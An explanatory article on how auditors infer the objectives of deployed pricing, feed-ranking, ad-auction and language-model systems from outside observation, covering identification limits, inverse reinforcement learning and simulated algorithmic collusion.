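# Inferring what deployed commercial algorithms actually optimize from outside observation

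## What does it mean for a deployed algorithm to optimize something, and what can outsiders see?

Companies use algorithms to set prices, choose which ads people see, order social media feeds and rank products in online shops. Developers build many of these systems to maximize some number, such as profit per sale or clicks per visit, but companies rarely disclose exactly which number. Researchers, journalists and regulators therefore try to work it out from outside. Their usual method is the algorithm audit, which *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes as sending an algorithm many queries and studying the outputs to learn how it works inside and what effects it may have.

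A shopper sees a pair of headphones for $60 on a website where her neighbor saw them for $52 an hour earlier. The seller's software may have predicted that she would pay more and raised the price to maximize profit. It may have assigned the two prices at random to learn how demand responds to price. Or the seller may have been clearing surplus stock when the neighbor looked, and has since sold it. Each explanation fits both prices. Sellers also run price tests and clearance sales to earn more, so profit may be the goal in all three cases. Whether the software "maximizes profit" depends on which level of the system one means.

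### Three levels of objective

The *business goal* is what the company wants from the system. Suppose, as a running example, that a social media company wants profit over many years. Developers cannot train a ranking model on profits ten years away, so they need a stand-in they can measure now. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, distinguishes an overarching goal, such as long-term profitability, from the recommender's purpose within that goal, such as raising engagement, and from the computational task the software carries out. Engagement means measurable user reactions, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

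The *coded objective* is the quantity that the developers programmed or trained the system to maximize. In a feed, it is often a score for each post. Models predict how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it and so on, and the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that when Twitter, now X, published part of its code in 2023, an accompanying documentation file gave replies 27 times the weight of likes. Suppose post A has a predicted 10 percent chance of a like and 1 percent chance of a reply, while post B has 4 percent and 3 percent. With those weights, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85, so B ranks higher. With equal weights, A would rank higher, with 0.11 to B's 0.07.

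A system's *effective objective* is an observer's best description of what it maximizes in use, which can differ from the objective in its code. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it only to find out more. If anger drives most replies on a network, a feed that weights replies heavily may behave much like one built to provoke anger, although no developer coded that goal and perhaps nobody in the company wanted it. The same code could have a different effective objective among calmer users, so an effective objective is always specific to a population and period.

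A company's business goal can also differ from the objective it codes. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of real deployments, found that companies often use engagement as a proxy for keeping customers, and that click rates in particular can mislead them about business value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a related gap mathematically, with a system that repeatedly recommends items to one user. The policy that maximizes engagement leaves the user considerably worse off than she could be, but a different policy gets close to the best possible result for her with very little loss of engagement. An outsider who measured only total engagement in that model could hardly tell which of the two policies was running.

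### Rules, predictions and inputs

A ranking system has many parts besides its objective. Bekavac and Mayer describe how X assembles its main feed. Software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from others. Models then score the candidates by predicted engagement. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that other software has flagged as unsafe. The last step mixes in advertisements and other modules.

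Suppose a user never sees posts from a local newspaper she follows. The gathering step may have missed them. A filter may have dropped them, for instance because they were more than 48 hours old. The models may have wrongly predicted that she would ignore them. Or the weights may favor reactions that local news seldom gets. Only the weights are part of the coded objective, but all four cases look the same on her screen.

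Wrong predictions are especially easy to mistake for an objective. If the developers weight likes and replies equally for posts A and B, but the model overestimates the chance of a reply to B at 8 percent, B scores 0.12 against 0.11 for A and ranks first, as it did under the 27-fold weight. An observer who sees only the order of the posts cannot distinguish a feed that weights replies heavily from one that predicts them badly.

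Rules and objectives are not always easy to distinguish. X's code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a factor that defaults to 0.75, though the company can override it in the live system. One could call this factor a rule about accounts the viewer does not follow or a term in the objective, and the order of the feed would be the same.

An algorithm's behavior also depends on its inputs, many of which come from people with purposes of their own. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which set out the first classification of audit designs, describes a group of YouTube uploaders who in 2012 used thumbnails showing cleavage and labeled their videos as responses to popular topical ones. The label presumably made YouTube's software more likely to recommend their videos next, and the uploaders earned advertising money from the views.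 A viewer of political videos might have concluded that YouTube had set out to pair politics with sex. Sandvig and colleagues don't attribute the pattern to ill intent among the designers, and they suggest that harmful behavior can be a property of an algorithm and its data together. They also warn that a single odd recommendation can have any number of causes. The shopper faces the same difficulty, and she needs more observations, preferably including some in which she controls what changes.

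### What an auditor can vary

Outsiders can get such observations in several ways, which differ mainly in what the auditor can deliberately change.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor can vary | What she cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped records: software copies what a site displays | Pages, search terms, time of collection | Most of what the site infers about a real user |
| Sock puppets: accounts that researchers run to imitate users | Stated age, location, accounts followed, clicks, history | How closely the accounts resemble real people; whether the platform blocks them |
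| Coordinated volunteers: real people who carry out set tasks | The task, its timing, the places it covers | Each volunteer's traits and past on the platform |
| Data donation: users or workers hand over the records a platform holds about them | Nothing, except whom to ask | Who agrees, and everything that shaped their records |
| An advertiser's own account: researchers buy real ads | Text, image, budget and target audience of the ads | Competing ads; what the platform reports about viewers |
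| Queries to a frozen copy of the system | Any input, one at a time, as often as needed | Live data and user reactions that the copy lacks |

All of these are loosely called black-box access, in which the auditor sees outputs, and sometimes chooses inputs, but cannot see the code, the training data or the logs. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, use the term more strictly. In their definition, the auditor submits any inputs she likes to an algorithm *f*, observes *f*(*x*) for each input *x*, and learns nothing else. A frozen copy of an algorithm fits that definition, but a live feed does not, because its output depends on a history that its own earlier recommendations helped to form. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, note that an auditor cannot find out what a live platform would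 have shown the same account under different inputs. She can only set up accounts, let them run and record what happens. Companies also change their algorithms often and without notice, as Metaxa and colleagues stress, so two queries a week apart may reach different systems.

A frozen copy removes both problems, but outsiders seldom get one. Cen and Alur say that one advantage of black-box tests is that they reflect exactly how an algorithm would behave in practice. Tests on a copy do this only to the extent that the auditor's inputs resemble those the live system receives. For a feed, those inputs include the reactions of millions of people.

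The more control a method for auditing live systems gives, the less realistic it tends to be. With sock puppets, an auditor can change one trait and hold the rest fixed, but Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, doubt that sock puppets imitate people well, especially beyond the first few interactions. Volunteers and data donors bring real histories, but they differ from one another in ways the researcher never observes, and those who agree to share may not be typical. Advertisers' accounts are unusual in letting researchers experiment on the platform's real audience, and Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, caution that such experiments can therefore affect the people who see the ads. Some platforms also offer an official data interface,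 which spares researchers from scraping, but the company decides what data to include.

### Outcome, causal effect, objective

Auditors draw three kinds of conclusion from this evidence, and each demands more than the one before.

The most modest claim describes an outcome, such as that a third of the posts in these feeds were angry, or that shoppers in one district saw higher prices than shoppers in another. Such a finding can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish what produced the pattern. The users may simply follow angry people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter before it became X, describes what users experienced and explicitly disclaims any strict causal assessment of what the algorithm did beyond the users' own preferences.

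A causal claim says how the output changes when one input changes and everything else stays the same. Morosini and colleagues give a precise version for feeds. Let *Y* be some property of what an account sees, such as the share of angry posts. Let *π* be the account's way of behaving, meaning how it reacts to any post it meets, and let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be two values of a signal that the platform can see, such as a stated age of 25 or 55. The causal effect of the signal is then

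E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*],

where E stands for the average over many runs. The important part is that *π* is the same in both terms. If an auditor compares real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds, the two groups also click on different things, and she cannot separate the platform's response to age from its response to clicks. Scripted accounts have the same flaw when researchers give the "older" account older habits. The definition also ties the result to the behavior that the auditor held fixed, so an effect measured on accounts that like everything need not hold for accounts that like nothing.

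Showing that an input changes an algorithm's output still does not show what the algorithm optimizes. Panigutti and colleagues cite an experiment with paired TikTok accounts in which following another user influenced the recommendations more than the other actions tested. The algorithm might respond strongly to follows because it is designed to increase them, or because they help it predict how long people will watch.

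To infer an objective, the auditor has to compare what the system did with what it would have done under each candidate objective. That takes assumptions about the options the system had, the predictions it made and the rules that bound it. Suppose, for example, that the auditor sees post B ranked above post A and somehow knows the four predicted probabilities, that the score is a weighted sum of likes and replies, and that no rule interfered. Write *w* for the weight of a reply relative to a like. B can outrank A only if 0.04 + 0.03*w* is greater than 0.10 + 0.01*w*, which means that *w* is greater than 3. She still can't tell whether *w* is 4, 27 or 1,000, and without the predicted probabilities she could infer nothing about it.

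Statisticians and economists say that data *identify* an answer when the data, together with stated assumptions, are compatible with that answer only. When they narrow the answer to a set, as with *w* greater than 3, the result is *partial identification*. More data of the same kind may not identify the answer. If the shopper collected a million pairs of prices from a million pairs of neighbors, she would know the average gap to the cent but might be no nearer to knowing the reason for it. She would learn more by opening a hundred accounts with the same history, loading the page on all of them at the same moment and comparing the prices. If the prices differed, a clearance sale that applied to everyone could not explain it, and a random test would become much more likely. Even so, formal results show that several objectives can remain compatible with unlimited observations of behavior.

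Sometimes outsiders learn what a system was for because someone at the company tells them. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents and that also listed other airlines' flights. Staff found they could favor American by choosing sorting criteria that matched its own flights, such as nonstop service. Such criteria also help travelers, so their use alone proves little. Travel agents and competitors grew suspicious when long, expensive American flights kept appearing first, and investigations followed. American's president, Robert Crandall, then told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was the competitive reason for building the system.

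Auditors of current platforms rarely get such candor, and most published audits stop at an outcome or a causal effect. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. They found that 87 used scraping that did not model any particular user, a method suited mainly to description. Another 48 scraped as users with chosen characteristics, 32 relied on crowdsourcing and 10 repurposed a platform's advertising tools. Only one examined source code, from open-source news apps. Bekavac and Mayer argue that output-based methods can show how a system behaves but not why, and Cen and Alur argue that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) compares six audit methods and lists only the code audit as useful for understanding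 which objectives a system optimizes. But Harpenau and colleagues observe that real codebases are too large and intricate for a reader to predict their results, and that misconduct is more likely to emerge when a system is used than to appear as an explicit line of code. An auditor may therefore find the coded objective by reading the code but still has to observe the running system to learn the effective one.

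## Why can several objectives explain the same behavior?

A firm sells a product that a share 1 − *p* of its customers will buy at price *p*, so everyone buys at a price of 0 and nobody at a price of 1. Each unit costs the firm *c*. The firm also owns a sister product, and every sale of the first product draws some custom away from the second, which costs the firm *d* in lost profit. If the firm wants the most profit from both products together, it maximizes

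(*p* − *c* − *d*)(1 − *p*).

A slightly higher price earns more from each remaining buyer but loses a few buyers. The two effects cancel when 1 + *c* + *d* − 2*p* = 0, so the best price is (1 + *c* + *d*)/2.

An outsider who knows the demand curve and sees a price of 0.6 can deduce only that *c* + *d* = 0.2. Software that ignores the sister product would charge 0.6 if its unit cost were 0.2. Software that counts the sister product's losses would charge the same price if *c* and *d* were both 0.1, or if *c* were 0 and *d* were 0.2. Watching the price for another year would only yield the same equation.

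Withdrawing the sister product can separate the two terms because it changes only *d*, and sets it to a known value, zero. The best price then becomes (1 + *c*)/2. If the price falls to 0.55, then *c* is 0.1 and *d* was 0.1 before the withdrawal. If the price stays at 0.6, then *c* is 0.2 and *d* was already zero. A change in costs would not separate them, because if a supplier charged 0.04 more per unit, the price would rise by 0.02 under every explanation.

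In practice it may be hard to change *d* without also changing demand, since some of the sister product's customers would presumably switch to the remaining product. If demand rose to 1.1 − *p*, the firm with *c* and *d* at 0.1 would charge (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6, as before, and an auditor who assumed unchanged demand would wrongly conclude that the firm had never counted the sister product. An auditor with sales figures could detect the mistake, because sales at that price would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, but an outsider who sees only prices could not.

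### Reading goals from choices

Economists call inferring goals from choices *revealed preference*. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on a day when basket B is cheaper, and buys B on a day when A is cheaper. No fixed preferences under which more is better can explain both purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of purchases contains no such cycle, of any length, some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Checking for cycles can therefore refute the claim that a buyer consistently maximizes such a function, but when there are none, a great many functions usually fit the same purchases.

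Computer scientists study the same problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The software then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. They identified the large size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. A reward belongs to the set if, in every situation, the observed action does at least as well in the long run as any alternative. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies because all actions then tie, as Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from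 humans* (2018).

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards that are small and mostly zero, and under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin. These rules make the problem solvable by computer, but they reflect the analyst's taste and are not evidence about the system.

Several objectives can explain a system's behavior even when that behavior varies. Suppose pricing software charges 0.6 on 80 percent of days and 0.5 on the rest. Analysts often assume that the probability of each action grows exponentially with its long-run value, so the frequencies indicate how much better one price is than the other. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, under this assumption, the logarithm of the observed probabilities is itself a reward that reproduces the behavior. Here that reward is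 log 0.8 for charging 0.6 and log 0.2 for charging 0.5, which fits perfectly but only restates how often the software charged each price. To find an informative effective objective, an auditor has to restrict the candidates beforehand, for instance to weighted sums of profit and sales.

The reasons for the variation are just as hard to recover. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) compares that computer-science model with dynamic discrete choice, a model economists use. In the economists' model, the agent always picks the best option given circumstances the analyst can't see, while in the computer-science model it randomizes on purpose. Kang proves that, with the standard settings, the two models produce the same behavior from the same reward, so no record of situations and actions can distinguish them. The shopper who saw two prices for the same headphones faced the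 same problem, because a random price test and a hidden reason can produce the same prices.

### Rewards that leave the best behavior unchanged

It is easy to dismiss a reward of zero, but other rewards that fit the same behavior look like different business strategies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward never alter the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. The other, now known as *potential shaping*, starts from any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each situation. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, it turns a reward *R*₁ into

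*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *s*′ the situation that follows, and *γ* a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a feed's reward *R*₁ is 1 for every click. Let *γ* be 0.9, and give regular users a potential of 10 and casual users a potential of 0. The resulting reward *R*₂ adds 9 to *R*₁ whenever a casual user becomes regular, subtracts 1 for each period in which a regular user stays regular, and subtracts 10 when one lapses. Anyone who read *R*₂ would conclude that the developers set out to form habits, but it ranks policies the same way as *R*₁ because the discounted additions sum to zero for any user who starts out casual. If the user becomes regular and stays regular, the later penalties of 1 add up to 9 after discounting and cancel the bonus. If the user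 lapses in the next period, the discounted penalty is also 9. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that no other kind of added term preserves the ranking in every environment.

The equivalence depends on how far ahead the system plans. A feed that maximized only the next period's reward would pursue the bonus of 9 and ignore the later penalties, so it would behave differently under the two rewards. An auditor who knew how far ahead the system plans could use that difference to tell the rewards apart, but outsiders seldom know this.

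### Goals or errors of planning?

So far we have assumed that the system pursues its objective well, apart from some well-behaved noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them, and people plan badly in systematic ways. They describe an agent as a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, which is compatible with any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always act in the observed way. And if a competent planner with some reward explains the behavior, a planner that does as badly as possible on the opposite reward explains it equally well.

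More ordinary errors can also look like goals. Suppose the unit cost is 0.1, and the pricing software ignores the sister product and overestimates demand as 1.1 − *p*. It charges 0.6, the same as software that counts the sister product's losses when *c* and *d* are both 0.1. Withdrawing the sister product distinguishes the two, although the auditor will then estimate the unit cost as 0.2 instead of 0.1. Withdrawal doesn't help if the error is about the sister product. Software that wrongly predicts a loss of 0.1 per sale when there is none would cut its price to 0.55 after the withdrawal, just as software that correctly predicts that loss would.

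Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not identify the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. A planner with the behavior built in, paired with a reward of zero, contains little else, so it is among the simplest. The incompetent planner with the opposite reward adds only two minus signs to the pair it mirrors, so it is about as simple. A faithful account of a person's wants and biases would probably be much longer, though the paper supports this claim only with qualitative reasons and a conjecture. Its formal results hold only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning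 beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

Some assumptions of this kind are easy to defend for commercial software. Developers build these systems to increase something, use standard methods, and would notice a tool that reliably minimized profit. These assumptions rule out the opposite reward and the reward of zero, but not ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong demand estimate or a badly predicted reply rate.

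### Reporting a set instead of a single answer

When several answers fit the data and the defensible assumptions, an analyst can report all of them. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) did this in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* for advertisers in the auctions that place ads beside Bing's search results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and higher bids tend to bring more clicks at a higher cost. The value of a click to the advertiser, *v*, is private. Earlier studies assumed that every bid was the best response to everyone else's, which typically lets the analyst calculate *v* from the bid. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that advertisers, or their bidding software, learn reasonably well, meaning that an advertiser's average profit is at most some amount *ε*, called regret, below what the best single fixed bid would have earned in hindsight.

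For any alternative bid *b*′, write Δ*P*(*b*′) for the change in clicks it would have brought and Δ*C*(*b*′) for the change in cost. A value *v* and a regret *ε* are compatible with the data if, for every *b*′,

*v* · Δ*P*(*b*′) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*′) + *ε*.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $150, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most the extra $50, so a click is worth at most $2.50. The lower bid would have saved $30 but lost 20 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1.50. If the advertiser may have a regret of up to $10, the range widens to between $1 and $3. Considering more alternative bids adds constraints, and if the range is empty, no fixed value per click explains the bids at that level of regret. Data from more auctions makes the ends of the range more precise but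 does not shrink it to a single value.

The researchers applied this to one week of bids from nine accounts, all in one industry and all changing their bids often. For almost 30 percent of the ads in an account, some value explained the bids with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret that could explain the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers bid about 60 percent of their inferred value on average. To calculate this figure, the researchers picked the value with the smallest relative regret from each set of possible values, and other values in the set would give other percentages. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), a follow-up, states that the method cannot pinpoint values without the assumption of mutual best responses.

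Even this set is narrow only because the researchers made strong assumptions about the objective's form. They assumed that each advertiser maximized value per click times clicks, minus cost, and that this value stayed fixed all week. An advertiser who wanted people to see the ad, whether or not they clicked, would not fit this model. The researchers also used the platform's records, including rival bids and click probabilities, to calculate what would have happened if an advertiser had bid differently. An outsider without those records cannot compute Δ*P* or Δ*C*. Audits that look for regret in a seller's prices have a similar problem, because the seller's unit cost, like the advertiser's value, is usually private.

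### Inferring a language model's reward

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each candidate objective. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried this on language models whose training reward they knew, so they could check the answer. They took models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then gave each original and its trained copy the same prompts and paired the outputs.

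The method treats each pair as a choice between the trained copy's output and the original's. It assumes that a text's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features, which the researchers took from the model's internal representation of the text. It also assumes that the trained copy's output is more likely to be preferred the more its reward exceeds that of the original's output. The method starts with a bell-shaped distribution around zero for every weight and updates the distribution in five rounds of data. A narrower distribution means that fewer reward functions remain plausible.

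The inferred reward ranked the trained copy's output above the original's in 75 percent of pairs for a version of Llama with about 1 billion parameters, and in 77 percent for one with 8 billion. With helpfulness as the hidden reward, the figure was about 73 percent for both. The researchers also used the inferred reward to train the original 1-billion-parameter model. Rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", a failure that appeared only when the reward was used for training.

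It is less clear whether the method removed ambiguity. Bou and colleagues compared the five-round procedure with a single round and found that the log-determinant, a measure of the distribution's volume, fell from −196 to −897, while accuracy on pairs went from 76 to 75 percent. They interpret the fall as a large gain in identification, but it could also come from the approximation they used, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same final distribution whether a fixed body of data arrives all at once or in five parts. The distribution also covers only weighted sums of the chosen features, so if the true reward is not such a sum, the method can become confident about a wrong one.

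Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their work is restricted to weighted sums, depends on good features and uses a classifier as ground truth. An outside auditor of a commercial product would have a more basic problem, because the method needs outputs from before and after the training in question, and companies rarely offer the earlier model for comparison. The auditor would also need a representation of the text that captures what the reward depends on.

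### Is it enough to predict behavior?

An auditor who can predict what a system will do may not need to know which of several equivalent objectives lies behind it. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, all the explanations of the price of 0.6 lead to the same prediction of what the firm will charge tomorrow if its costs, products and customers stay the same.

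Regulators, however, often want to know what an algorithm optimizes so that they can change the conditions it operates under. A competition authority might consider making the firm sell the sister product to another company. The product would stay on the market, so demand for the first product would not change as long as the new owner kept the old price. The firm would then charge 0.6 if *d* had been zero, 0.55 if it had been 0.1 and 0.5 if it had been 0.2. A model that predicted every past price perfectly could still be wrong about the effect of the sale, and testing it on past prices would not reveal the error.

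Suppose that showing a certain video leads half the time to a long viewing and half the time to the user closing the app. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 4 for the viewing and −2 for the closed app, so the feed's choices under those odds can't reveal which of the two rewards it optimizes. If the odds shift so that 90 percent of users close the app, the averages become 1 and −1.4, and a feed that optimizes the second reward may stop showing the video. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on outcomes in this way, the data put essentially no constraint on an action's average reward wherever the odds have changed.

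Even knowing an algorithm's objective would not always let an observer predict its choices in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize a known score and correctly predicts each treatment's effect on its current patients. Two internal models of the disease are consistent with everything observed so far, but they favor different treatments for new patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, these patients average 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second. Under the other, they average 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second. Bellot and colleagues show that past behavior sometimes allows an observer to rule out certain choices in new conditions, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

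An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the new conditions directly, as researchers do when they change one trait of a test account. But nobody can test a forced sale or a new law on the whole market beforehand, so the forecast must rely on assumptions about both what the system maximizes and what it predicts.

### What narrows the set

Known costs narrow the possible objectives most directly. If invoices show that *c* is 0.1, the price of 0.6 implies that *d* is 0.1, without withdrawing anything. Economists who use the models Kang describes similarly fix the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. An anchor chosen for convenience also produces a unique answer, but that answer is only as accurate as the anchor.

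When costs are unknown, the auditor needs variation that changes one term but not the others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies a problem similar to *c* + *d*, in which agents care partly about their own rewards and partly about those of others. By observing the same agent in different groups, an analyst can rule out any reward that explains its behavior in one group but not in another. If the analyst knows how altruistic the agents are, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can be enough to recover its own reward up to a constant. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), one player varies its own behavior to put the other in new situations, because even unlimited data from a single game generally don't determine the full reward.

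Some conditions reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where every reward that fits the best behavior in the first also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second fail in the first. An auditor who studied only the second could settle on one of those rewards. Variation of any kind helps only if the auditor can assume the system is reasonably competent, because Armstrong and Mindermann's planners can be made to fit behavior in every environment at once.

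An auditor can also compare a few candidate objectives instead of trying to recover the objective from scratch. Suppose she doesn't know *c* but has good reason to place it between 0.05 and 0.12, and wants to know only whether the software counts the sister product's losses. Software that ignored those losses would charge between 0.525 and 0.56, so a price of 0.6 is evidence against that explanation. Economists test conduct in real markets the same way, by comparing rival assumptions about whose profits a firm considers when it sets a price. The best candidate on the list may still be wrong. Software that ignored the sister product and overestimated demand could also charge 0.6, and the comparison could identify this explanation only if the auditor had included it.

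## Do pricing algorithms built to maximize their own profit behave as if they did?

Researchers who build their own pricing software know what objective they coded, so they can check what an outsider would infer from its prices. Economists and computer scientists have run many such experiments in simulated markets. They give each seller a program built to maximize that seller's own profit, and let the programs set prices against one another without communicating. In many experiments, prices settle well above the competitive benchmark, which is the price that would result if each seller chose its best price given what its rivals charge. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the programs are good at maximizing their own profit or because they are bad at it.

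### How Q-learning chooses a price

Most of this debate goes back to an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Its two sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that stores what it has learned in a table. Each row stands for a pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the previous period, and each column stands for a price the seller could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, its Q-value, estimates the seller's total discounted profit if it charges that price now and the best available prices afterwards.

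In every period, the program finds the row for the latest pair of prices, usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, and observes its profit and the rival's price. It then corrects the one cell it has just used:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next row).

The discount factor *δ* is 0.95. The learning rate *α* sets how far the program moves its estimate toward the latest evidence, and was 0.15 in the main experiment.

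Suppose both sellers have been charging a high price that earns each of them 0.33 per period. Continuing forever is worth 0.33/(1 − 0.95) = 6.6. One program's table lists the value of a price cut as 7.0, so the program cuts its price. It earns 0.40 in that period, but the rival responds with a low price, and the highest Q-value in the next row is only 6.0. Based on this result, the cut is worth 0.40 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.1, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 7.0 + 0.15 × 6.1 = 6.865. If every further cut has the same result, the estimate falls below 6.6 after the fourth one, and the program then keeps the high price, even though it was not programmed with any information about rivals or retaliation.

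The program must also try prices that look unprofitable, because it never updates the Q-value of a price it doesn't charge. Calvano and colleagues made it choose a price at random with probability *e*^(−*βt*) in period *t*, where *β* was 4 × 10⁻⁶. It chose at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions, one of which is that the environment stays the same. A rival that is also learning breaks that condition, so the researchers had to check afterwards how well each program had learned.

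### Two sellers and a forced price cut

The two simulated products were similar but not identical, and each cost 1 per unit to supply. The share of customers who bought product *i* was

*q*ᵢ = *e*^((2 − *p*ᵢ)/*μ*) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/*μ*) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/*μ*) + 1),

where *μ* was 0.25. A smaller *μ* makes customers readier to switch to the cheaper product, and the 1 stands for the option of buying neither. The competitive benchmark in this market is a price of about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the two sellers' combined profit, is about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session when neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods.

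They measured the result with an index of profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly pricing. With 10,000 potential customers, each seller would earn about 2,229 per period at the competitive price and 3,375 at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.78, each earns 3,230, so Δ is 1,001/1,146, or about 0.87. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average index ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent, and it fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

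An outsider could easily misread such prices. In this market, a seller that sets the best price for the current period and gives its rival's profit a weight of *λ* charges

*p* = *c* + *μ*/(1 − *q* − *λq*),

where *c* is the unit cost and *q* its share of customers. At a price of 1.78, *q* is 0.414. An outsider who knew that *c* was 1 would calculate that *λ* was 0.64, as if each seller valued a dollar of its rival's profit at 64 cents. Yet the code gives the rival's profit no weight at all. An outsider who did not know the cost could explain the same price by competition between sellers whose unit cost was 1.35.

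Calvano and colleagues could look further, because the finished tables show what each program would do in any situation. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then returned control to it. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by lowering its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices had recovered after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs charged less than the forced price in the next period, which would be unexpected if prices were just drifting back to their usual level.

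High prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. When the researchers lowered *δ* to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the index fell to 16 percent. It was similarly low for programs with no memory of past prices, and the coarse price grid alone could account for up to about 12 percent. In roughly half of the main sessions, each program's pricing was the best response to the other's, and the average program gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit it could have made. On this evidence, the programs did maximize their own long-run profit. The 64-cent calculation was wrong because it applies only to sellers who ignore the future.

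### Learned punishment or poor learning?

Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Programs can also charge high prices because they have not learned that a cut would raise their profit. Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated battery operators and found that their programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that such behavior may come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. They also find that a regulator may be able to prevent it by intervening while the programs learn.

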